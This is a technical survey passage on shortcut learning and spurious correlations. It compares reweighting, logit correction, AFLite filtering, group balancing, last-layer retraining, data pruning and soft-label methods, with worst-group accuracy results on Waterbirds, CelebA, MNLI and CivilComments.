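Labelling the groups takes a lot of work. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, avoid it by training two networks at once. The first learns from the loss $(1-p_y^q)/q$, whose gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^q$. With $q=0.7$, an example that the network already predicts at 0.97 keeps 98% of its gradient, while one at 0.10 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it found easy at the start. The second network trains on hard labels with the weight

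$$w = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2} ,$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks. If these are 0.03 and 0.5, as on a typical shortcut example, the weight is 0.06. If they are 4 and 1, it is 0.8.

Nam and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images. On test images with no such link, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 59.7%. The method depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the task. When Nam and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the colour, with the digit as a possible shortcut, ordinary training already reached almost 100% accuracy.

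Logit correction keeps the same pair of networks but replaces the weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, start from the measure they want to maximize, group-balanced accuracy, which is the plain average of the accuracies of all groups. An error in a small group lowers this average more than an error in a large one, so the best prediction divides the probability of each label and shortcut value by how common that combination is. If each input has exactly one shortcut value $a$, this amounts to subtracting $\ln P(y,a)$ from the logits of an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues build the correction into training by using the logits

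$$z_k + \ln \hat P(k,a)$$

in the cross-entropy loss and the plain $z_k$ at test time. The first network's prediction stands in for the unknown $a$, and a running average of its predictions supplies $\hat P$.

On land backgrounds in Waterbirds, landbirds are 62 times as common as waterbirds, so in training, logit correction lowers the waterbird logit by $\ln 62$, or about 4.1, relative to the landbird logit. For a waterbird on land, the network has to overcome this gap with evidence from the bird. With equal plain logits, the gradient on the correct logit is −0.98 for a waterbird on land and −0.02 for a landbird on land. These values are almost the same as those in the product-of-experts table because logit correction is a product of experts whose bias model is the frequency of each label given the shortcut.

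Liu and colleagues compared their loss, logit correction, with Learning from Failure's weights on recognizing age from photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy on the minority group was 62.2% with the weights, 66.5% with logit correction, and 69.7% when they also blended minority images with majority images of the same class. They attribute the advantage to larger margins on minority examples, which weights alone do little to produce. The derivation of their loss is less certain to hold for text, where one sentence pair can contain several shortcuts, and it concerns the average over groups rather than the worst group.

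### Worst-group results from 2019 to 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which calculates all its weights before training begins. It starts from a reference set of validation images that go against the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. An existing image network converts each image into a list of numbers. Using the distances between these lists, POTER finds the way to shift the training examples' weight onto reference examples of the same class that minimises the weighted total distance. Each training example $i$ has a score $f_i$ for how much that total would rise if the example had more weight. Its final weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for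 landbirds on land.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that an ordinary model got wrong, while AFR retrains only the last layer with more weight on such examples. LEIA makes a small correction to the logits in the directions where a trained model's errors are concentrated. Only Group DRO needs group labels for the training data. Ordinary training uses no group labels, and most of the other methods use them only in the validation data.

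| Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 | Jo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 2019 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 | Jo and colleagues |
| Learning from Failure | 2020 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 58.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 2021 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 | Jo and colleagues |
| Logit correction | 2022 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 70.3 | Liu and colleagues |
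| AFR | 2023 | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | Jo and colleagues |
| LEIA | 2026 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | Jo and colleagues |
| POTER | 2026 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 | Jo and colleagues |

Many of these figures come from the papers that proposed the methods, each with its own settings, so differences of a point or two mean little. The best result on Waterbirds has hardly changed since 2019, but methods now need less annotation to reach it. POTER still reached 89.8% when Jo and colleagues cut its reference set from 599 images to about 60. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.7% for both POTER and Group DRO, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training.

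### Mislabelled examples

Reweighting keeps the labels as they are, which is an advantage only if they are correct. If an annotator had marked the bamboo-stick hypothesis as entailment by mistake, a bias model would give that label a probability near 0, so reweighting would give the mislabelled example a weight near 1. Neither the bias model's probability nor the loss shows whether an example is mislabelled or is a useful exception to the shortcut.

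Even a small rate of label error can lead a reweighting method to emphasize mostly mislabelled images. If 20% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 700 landbirds on land would carry the label "waterbird", alongside about 45 genuine waterbirds on land. If a method emphasized images with this label and background, about 94% of them would be mislabelled.

Jo and colleagues ran this kind of test, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell sharply for most methods. They included KNN-RAD because it was designed for noisy labels. It first uses similar images to correct each label.

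| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

POTER was robust to mislabelled training examples because its weights don't depend on the loss. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight. This protection depends on the reference set, which normally has clean labels. When 30% of the reference labels were flipped instead, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%.

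Jo and colleagues then put the noise only in the minority groups and compared POTER with KNN-RAD. On Waterbirds, with 60% of the minority labels wrong, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% and POTER to 78.3%. They didn't run Group DRO under these conditions.

Noise did less damage on CivilComments, the one text dataset Jo and colleagues used, and POTER had no clear advantage there. At 30% noise, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR had worst-group accuracies of about 63%, while Group DRO had 50.1%. They explain that the main imbalance in this dataset is the scarcity of toxic comments, which simple class balancing can correct.

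### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

Weighting methods have settings such as $C$, $q$ and $\tau$, which researchers usually choose by accuracy on validation groups. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when those groups are tiny, as they might be in medicine. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. A group of two can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so one changed prediction in it moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. That is more than most differences between settings that a researcher would want to detect.

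Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO with true group labels and with labels estimated by clustering the image regions a model relied on. In one dataset, the task was to recognize a smile and the shortcut was how visible a watermark was. The estimated labels were poor, and only 6 of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Yet worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones. Label quality can't plausibly explain the higher score, and Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely cause of such swings.

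Group DRO still raised average group accuracy in all nine of Delzer and Bender's main comparisons, sometimes by a lot. On one set of tissue images from two hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 75.6%. But they applied it to models that had already learned the shortcut, rather than from the start of training as Sagawa and colleagues intended, so these results may understate how well it can work.

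## The case for filtering or rebalancing the data instead

Filtering or rebalancing changes which examples the dataset contains, whereas soft labels and example weights leave the shortcut in the dataset and try to keep the model from relying on it. Crowd workers wrote too many contradictions with "not", so removing some of those examples would correct the imbalance in the data itself. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, all shortcuts that arise during data collection come from selection bias, which means that the examples aren't a random sample of the cases they stand for. A better selection could therefore remove these shortcuts. A corrected dataset also works with any model and any loss, and researchers can filter the test data in the same way, so that a model no longer scores well by using the shortcut.

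The argument applies less directly to Waterbirds, where even a fair sample of real birds would contain the shortcut.

### How AFLite filters a dataset

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples whose labels are easy to predict, without anyone having to describe the shortcut first. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method for a dataset of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely and gave it a theoretical basis. The ideal subset is the one on which a simple classifier does worst on held-out examples, but there are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates the search by removing examples in rounds.

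1. Train RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa-base, on a random 10% of the training set, then set those examples aside. Use this model to convert every remaining sentence pair into a fixed list of numbers.
2. Choose 50,000 of the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on their lists of numbers, and predict the labels of all the others. Do this for 64 random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
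4. Among the examples that score at least 0.75, remove the 10,000 with the highest scores.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75 or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

In the first round, each example receives about 58 predictions. If 55 of them are correct, the example scores 0.95 and will probably be removed. Reducing SNLI to 182,000 examples takes about 31 rounds at this rate. Filtering in rounds matters because each removal changes what the next classifiers can learn. Once most of the contradictions containing "not" have been removed, the word predicts little and the remaining ones that contain it become harder to classify. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still reached 72.1% on the filtered data, compared with 62.6% after AFLite.

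They also tested the method on artificial data. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, but 75% of them had extra features that revealed the class. With the widest gap between the circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a nonlinear classifier, which can separate the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the narrowest gap, the nonlinear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 70.7%, so filtering also made the real task harder.

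### AFLite's results

Le Bras and colleagues compared the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data. The table shows RoBERTa-large's percentage accuracy on the HANS pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, averaged over five runs.

| Part of HANS, non-entailment only | All of SNLI (550,000) | Random subset (182,000) | AFLite (182,000) |
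|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| Complete phrase or clause | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

Removing two thirds of the data with AFLite made the model better than training on everything, while removing the same amount at random made it worse on all three parts. AFLite's advantage was smaller on other challenge sets. On pairs that need world knowledge, the random subset gave the best result, with 56.4% against 53.9% for AFLite and 51.8% for the full dataset.

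The HANS results cover only the half of the pairs where the correct answer is non-entailment. A model could improve on these just by choosing "entailment" less often. This may explain part of the gain, because the filtered dataset has many more neutral examples than contradictions, and neutral counts as non-entailment on HANS.

In the best-known result from these experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test examples, using a stricter version of the filter that kept only 92,000 training examples. The drop shows that the filtered dataset is harder, but it doesn't measure the cost in in-distribution accuracy, because the test examples changed too. They don't report how a model trained on filtered data does on the original test examples. Training on a random 92,000 examples gave 88.3%, so most of SNLI adds little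 for a model as well pretrained as RoBERTa.

Part of the new difficulty comes from the loss of shortcuts. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. One removed pair has the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", labelled "contradiction". Both sentences could be true, so the label seems to depend on the word "not". In another removed pair, the hypothesis "A man smiles" follows simply but validly from a sentence about a man who smiles behind a food stand.

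On images, the loss of data mattered more. EfficientNet-B7, an image network trained from scratch, scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A after training on all of ImageNet. After training on 40% of the images, it scored 10.4% when AFLite selected them and 8.5% when they were selected at random. Le Bras and colleagues point out that language models start with knowledge from pretraining, which these image networks lacked. Filtering therefore does less harm when a model has already learned much of what it could have learned from the discarded examples.

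### Balancing the groups

If the groups are known, researchers don't need to guess which examples to remove. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. They compared the result with Group DRO and with a form of example reweighting that samples equally from each group without discarding any data. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

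| Dataset | Data kept in balanced subset | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3.4% | 79.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 67.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 18.9% | 61.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

On three of the four datasets, throwing away most of the data did about as well as Group DRO, and training was several times faster. The ordinary models did much better on the image datasets than in most other studies, because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

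Removing examples can work where reweighting them fails. On perfectly separable data, an unregularized linear model learns the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose one class has examples at 1 and 2 on a line, and the other has examples at 6 and 9. The boundary ends up at 4, midway between 2 and 6. Giving the example at 2 any smaller positive weight doesn't move the boundary, but removing the example moves it to 3.5. Deep networks behaved similarly. Among models with little regularization, average worst-group accuracy was 12 points lower with balanced sampling and 10.3 points lower with Group DRO, but only 1.5 points lower with the balanced subset.

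*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for classifiers of this kind, balancing groups by removing examples helps when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group then contains more extreme examples, which strongly influence the decision boundary.

MultiNLI is the exception in the table. Only 7% of its training examples contain one of the negation words that define the groups, so balancing removes about 96% of the data to correct a fairly limited shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data cancels most of the benefit. In their example, the premise contains "remembering" and the hypothesis contains "forgot". The Group DRO model recognized the contradiction, but the model trained on the balanced subset did not. They chose this example by hand, so it only illustrates the explanation.

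Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for training on the balanced subset and 15.6 points for ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used balanced data without discarding the rest. They first trained a network normally on all the data. Then they replaced its last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores, and trained only the new layer on a small set with groups of equal size.

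Rebalancing the data works if the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. To check this, researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. When the background matched the bird type in the usual 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When it matched in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Even the second network, trained without any images of waterbirds on land, could recognize the birds when the background wasn't misleading.

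Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

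On MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by just 0.7. Training the whole network on a balanced subset had gained little on this dataset, which suggests that the discarded examples were useful for learning features even though they contained the shortcut. Last-layer retraining has a slight advantage in this comparison because it also trains on validation examples, which most other methods use only to choose settings.

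Last-layer retraining can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In another experiment, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and the digit always matched the label. Retraining recovered the harder feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that a network may also discard a useful feature before its last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining still needs a balanced set in which the shortcut doesn't hold, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also notes.

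### Pruning the hardest examples

AFLite is based on the assumption that the easiest examples do the harm. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed all MultiNLI training examples with negation words and measured each remaining example's difficulty by its prediction error early in training. They then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions, and to the end of test examples from the other two classes.

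| Training data | Worst-group accuracy on test examples with "never" |
|---|---|
| No added "never" | 67.42% |
| "Never" in the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| "Never" in the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

A likely reason is that the model soon learns to classify an easy contradiction from its meaning, so relying on "never" would reduce its error very little. For a hard contradiction, the added word may be the easiest way to get the answer right. Mulchandani and Kim found the same contrast when they drew a line through 100 photographs. They conclude that easy examples don't contribute to the shortcut, but the 12-point drop in the second row suggests that they contribute something.

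How to prune depends on how strong the shortcut is. In one of Mulchandani and Kim's tests with face photographs, half of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The shortcut was weak enough that men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard, so pruning the hardest examples of each class removed the most harmful ones without needing group labels. On Waterbirds, the background makes most shortcut examples easy, so the hardest images are mainly exceptions to the shortcut, which are needed for training. There, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to prune only the hardest examples within the shortcut groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9%, and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%.

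These results are hard to reconcile with AFLite's, and Mulchandani and Kim don't compare the two methods. The difference may come from the shortcut tested, which is word overlap in HANS and negation in their MultiNLI experiments. AFLite also removes so much data that it may discard many of the harder shortcut examples.

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing general-purpose methods for pruning datasets can produce highly biased classifiers. Removing shortcut examples after training may be too late. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks trained for 70 epochs with shortcut examples and then another 70 without them still relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

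### Shortcut examples worth keeping

Even when a shortcut could solve an example, a model may have learned to solve it another way. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this by comparing BERT with two kinds of bias model, one that saw only the hypothesis or claim and one that was much smaller than BERT. In validation examples that both BERT and the bias model classified correctly, they deleted one word at a time and measured how much the correct class's score changed. If the two models' scores depended on different words, the models had probably solved the example in different ways.

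On MNLI, the hypothesis-only model and BERT were both right on 5,381 examples, 54.8% of the validation set. They relied on clearly different words in 1,723 of these (32%). The share was also about a third in two of the other three comparisons, and close to half for the small model on FEVER. To decide what counted as clearly different, Amirkhani and Pilehvar had two people judge 1,000 examples. The two people's judgments agreed closely with the automatic measure.

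In one MNLI example, the bias model relied mainly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT used "never worked" together with "worked" in the premise, as the task requires. Discarding this example would remove useful evidence because of a shortcut that BERT didn't depend on. In three of the four comparisons, the models disagreed in this way most often on entailments, where the premise supports the hypothesis, and least often on contradictions. Filters might therefore do less damage if they removed contradictions more readily than entailments.

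Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that BERT could have been using a different shortcut in these cases. Their measure also covers models trained on the full dataset, so it doesn't show whether BERT would solve the remaining examples equally well after a filter had removed these cases.

### How this compares with soft labels

| Method | What it needs in advance | Training data it discards |
|---|---|---|
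| Confidence regularization | A bias model, built for a known shortcut or trained on a small sample | None |
| AFLite | A model to supply the features, and a point at which to stop | About two thirds of SNLI |
| Group-balanced subset | The group of every training example | 81% to 97% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | None |
| Pruning, weak shortcut | No group labels | 4% to 20% in one image test |
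| Pruning, strong shortcut | The group of every training example | At least half of Waterbirds |

Soft labels usually preserve more information than filtering does. In the earlier example, the target of 0.475 for entailment still marks it as the most likely answer, whereas a deleted example provides no training signal. But this advantage disappears when the bias weight is close to 1, because the nearly uniform target trains the student to assign similar probabilities to every label, even if the answer is obvious. If the example were deleted, the student could still apply what it learned from other examples.

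Neither soft labels nor AFLite needs group labels for training. The greater difficulty is choosing AFLite's stopping point and SoftLE's confidence threshold, since choosing either well requires data in which the shortcut fails.

When nearly every example carries the shortcut, as in the Quora data, balancing discards most of the data. If there are no exceptions, the smallest group is empty and balancing is impossible. Soft labels keep the data but don't solve the problem. If every example has a high shortcut degree, the method softens all the labels by a similar amount, much like label smoothing, and nothing in the data shows which feature the model should prefer. Last-layer retraining can still work because its balanced set may come from elsewhere.

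Another option is to add the missing examples. Delzer and Bender tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which edits training images just enough to change a model's answer and adds the results to the dataset. If changing only the background turns a "landbird" into a "waterbird" for the model, the edited image is a new exception to the shortcut. The method was the most consistently effective of those they compared when data was scarce and exceptions were few, and it was the only one that didn't need group labels.

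## Do soft labels do anything that weights cannot?

Whether soft labels do anything that weights cannot depends on where they put the probability taken from the true class. SoftLE puts it on a dummy class, which makes its loss a form of example reweighting plus a side task. Confidence regularization and LTGR put it on the other real classes, and no weighted hard label has the same best fit. This difference may not explain their results, because researchers usually stop training BERT long before it could fit its targets exactly.

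### SoftLE as reweighting

Let $q$ be the probability that the student gives to the dummy class, and let $r_k = p_k/(1-q)$ be its probabilities for the real classes, rescaled to sum to 1. The true class $y$ then has $p_y = (1-q)\,r_y$. Substituting this into SoftLE's loss for an example with shortcut degree $s$ gives

$$-(1-s)\log p_y - s\log q \;=\; \big[-s\log q-(1-s)\log(1-q)\big] \;+\; (1-s)\,(-\log r_y) .$$

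The last term is the ordinary hard-label loss on the real classes, weighted by $1-s$. The bracket is the binary cross-entropy between $s$ and $q$, which trains the student on a side task of outputting the shortcut degree.

Suppose the student predicts (0.05, 0.80, 0.05, 0.10), the second class is correct and $s = 0.4$. Then $q = 0.10$ and $r_y = 0.80/0.90 = 0.889$. The side-task loss is 0.984 and the weighted hard-label loss is 0.071, for a total of 1.055. Calculating the loss directly from the target (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4) gives the same number.

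Only $r$ affects the student's answers, because He and colleagues discard the dummy class at test time. The side task can still influence $r$ during training. Its gradient on the logit of real class $k$ is $(s-q)\,r_k$, so while $q$ is below $s$, it lowers the logit of the leading class most. In the example, the side task contributes +0.267 to the gradient on the true logit and the weighted loss contributes −0.067, so the next step lowers that logit. A weighted hard label can never do this. Once $q$ reaches $s$, which is 0.4 here, only the weighted loss remains, and it widens the gap between the true class and the others for as long as training runs.

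SoftLE is mild when viewed as reweighting. With He and colleagues' constants, the weight never falls below 0.535, so an example that keeps its hard label counts less than twice as much as any other. If 90% of the examples have a weight of about 0.55 and the other 10% have a weight of 1, that 10% makes up 17% of the total weight. Weighting by $1-b_y$, by contrast, can make one example count thirty times as much as another.

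Because of the factor $1-s$, SoftLE focuses less on the confident examples, as product of experts does. He and colleagues nevertheless distinguish the two methods, saying that SoftLE scales those examples down while product of experts focuses less on them. On MNLI, SoftLE also scores close to an earlier reweighting method that they list, with 81.2% against 81.4% in-distribution and 68.1% against 68.6% on HANS. The gaps are larger on FEVER-Symmetric, where reweighting scores 1.4 points higher on the first version and SoftLE scores 2.0 points higher on the second. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the side task, because the reweighting method calculates its weights differently. A direct test would train a student on hard labels with weights of $1-s$ and no dummy class, which He and colleagues didn't try.

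The side task could affect the main task through the layers both outputs share. It trains the network to recognize examples on which the teacher was confident. This might help the network distinguish shortcuts from other features, or might lead it to represent the shortcut more clearly.

### Finite and infinite logit gaps

Confidence regularization doesn't split in this way. For the inference pair with a bias weight of 0.8, its target was 0.475 for entailment, 0.285 for neutral and 0.240 for contradiction. The loss is lowest when the student outputs these probabilities, which puts the entailment logit $\ln(0.475/0.285) = 0.51$ above the neutral one. With a weighted hard label, the gradient on the true logit is $w(p_y - 1)$, which for any positive weight $w$ reaches zero only when $p_y$, the probability the student gives the true label, is 1.

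| Training target for the inference pair | Entailment probability at the lowest loss | Gap between entailment and neutral logits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, weight 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Hard label, weight 0.2 | 1 | Infinite |
| SoftLE, $s = 0.4$ | 1, without the dummy class | Infinite |
| LTGR | 0.580 | 0.93 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.475 | 0.51 |

For two classes, label smoothing that puts probability $\varepsilon$ on the wrong class is equivalent to a hard label with weight $1-2\varepsilon$ plus the penalty $\varepsilon\log(2+2\cosh t)$ on the logit gap $t$. The same holds if $\varepsilon$ varies between examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the hard label has a weight of 0.4, and the penalty stops the gap from growing beyond 0.85. Ordinary soft labels therefore contain a weighted hard-label loss, as SoftLE does. SoftLE adds a side task to that loss, while ordinary soft labels add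 a direct limit on confidence.

Weights could reproduce this limit if researchers also gave weight to wrong labels. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, training on the soft label above is equivalent to training on three copies of the sentence pair, labelled "entailment" with weight 0.475, "neutral" with weight 0.285 and "contradiction" with weight 0.240. No model can fit all three copies, so the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the weights. Example reweighting keeps only the copy with the true label, and a model can always lower its loss on that copy by becoming more confident in that label.

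### What remains of the weights after long training

The missing limit matters because it lets a model outgrow its weights. Suppose training could change the logit gap of one example without affecting the others. Starting from zero, the gap $t$ after a training time $\tau$ would satisfy

$$t + e^{t} - 1 = w\tau .$$

An example with a weight of 0.2 takes five times as long to reach any given gap as one with a weight of 1. When the full-weight example has a gap of 3, the down-weighted one has a gap of 1.4, and by the time the first reaches 10, the second has reached 8.4. The difference stays at about 1.6, so it becomes a smaller fraction of both gaps as they grow.

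Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights also fades in real networks. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images that the network labelled "dog", but by the end they had no clear relation to that share. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. The weights also had little effect when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the network could still fit every label.

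A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the example weights' influence, but dropout didn't. Removing training images from one class, instead of lowering their weight, did change the predictions. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that training on a balanced subset worked better than weighting in models with little regularization.

Later theory explains why the weights lose their effect. According to Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that weighted and ordinary training of linear classifiers on separable data end at the same max-margin boundary, as in the earlier example of points on a line. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, by Zhai and colleagues, extends the result to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO.

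Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The example weights change the size of these multiples, but if no input is a linear combination of the others, only one total fits every label exactly, so any training run that reaches zero error must end with that total. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. A weak L2 penalty didn't change this. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the three models differed, but none still fitted the training data completely.

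The same argument shows that changing a label changes the final model, while changing a weight doesn't, because the model has to fit the labels exactly. Soft labels with cross-entropy work similarly, because each one specifies finite gaps between logits that the model has to match.

The effect of logit correction also fades, as that of weights does. Logit correction adds a constant to a logit during training, which Zhai and colleagues note affects the course of training but not the final direction of a linear model. A shift of 4.1 matters when the logits are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. Product of experts also adds a fixed amount to each logit, so the same should apply to it. The result depends on the loss, however. Zhai and colleagues cite work in which weights do affect the final linear classifier, using a loss that falls more slowly than cross-entropy at large margins.

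Weights could still have been useful in the BERT experiments. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, and the most strongly weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training is limited in length, weights still matter because they affect the margin and the balance between the training and target distributions. The large gain from product of experts on PAWS confirms that changing how much examples count can have a big effect within a normal training run. The theory also covers only linear and very wide networks, and Byrd and Lipton tested only weights that were the same for every example in a class.

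### Do finite gaps help against shortcuts?

A different end point is useful only if the resulting model relies less on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues give some reason to expect that it will, since equal margins ruled out the shortcut in their linear task. They also note that weighting leads to the same max-margin model as ordinary training.

Label smoothing isn't one of the four losses they tested, but it also penalizes margins beyond a certain point, which is $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ for two classes with a probability of $\varepsilon$ on the wrong one. One of the four losses adds a penalty on the squared output to ordinary cross-entropy. The smoothing penalty has nearly the same shape when the margin $t$ is small, since $\ln(2+2\cosh t)$ is close to $2\ln 2 + t^2/4$.

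Puli and colleagues compared these losses with Just Train Twice, a weighting method. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs, for settings chosen with and without group labels in the validation data.

| Method | Group labels for choosing settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
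| Squared-output penalty | Yes | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary training | No | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Squared-output penalty | No | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

The penalty did better than weighting on both image datasets, and on all three datasets when no group labels were available. This is the best evidence here that limiting margins can achieve something weighting doesn't. But it covers only one weighting method, which scored 12 points higher on Waterbirds in Jo and colleagues' comparison.

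The theory also applies less well to BERT than to the linear task. The proof that equal margins rule out the shortcut requires more examples than parameters. BERT has far more parameters than MNLI has training examples, so a BERT model could give every example the same margin and still use the shortcut. Confidence regularization also doesn't train towards equal margins. For the same teacher prediction, its target gap between entailment and neutral is 0.51 at a bias weight of 0.8 and 2.43 at 0.05. The equal-margin argument therefore supports uniform smoothing more directly, though Chidambaram and Ge's results count against that too.

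### A perfect student would give the teacher's answers

Unlike weighted hard labels, confidence regularization can train a student to repeat its teacher's mistakes. The power scaling keeps the teacher's ranking of the classes for any bias weight below 1, so a student that fitted its targets perfectly would predict the teacher's top class on every training example, including the ones the teacher gets wrong. A student that fitted weighted hard labels perfectly would predict the true label on every example. So would a perfect SoftLE student, because its target leaves no probability on the wrong classes.

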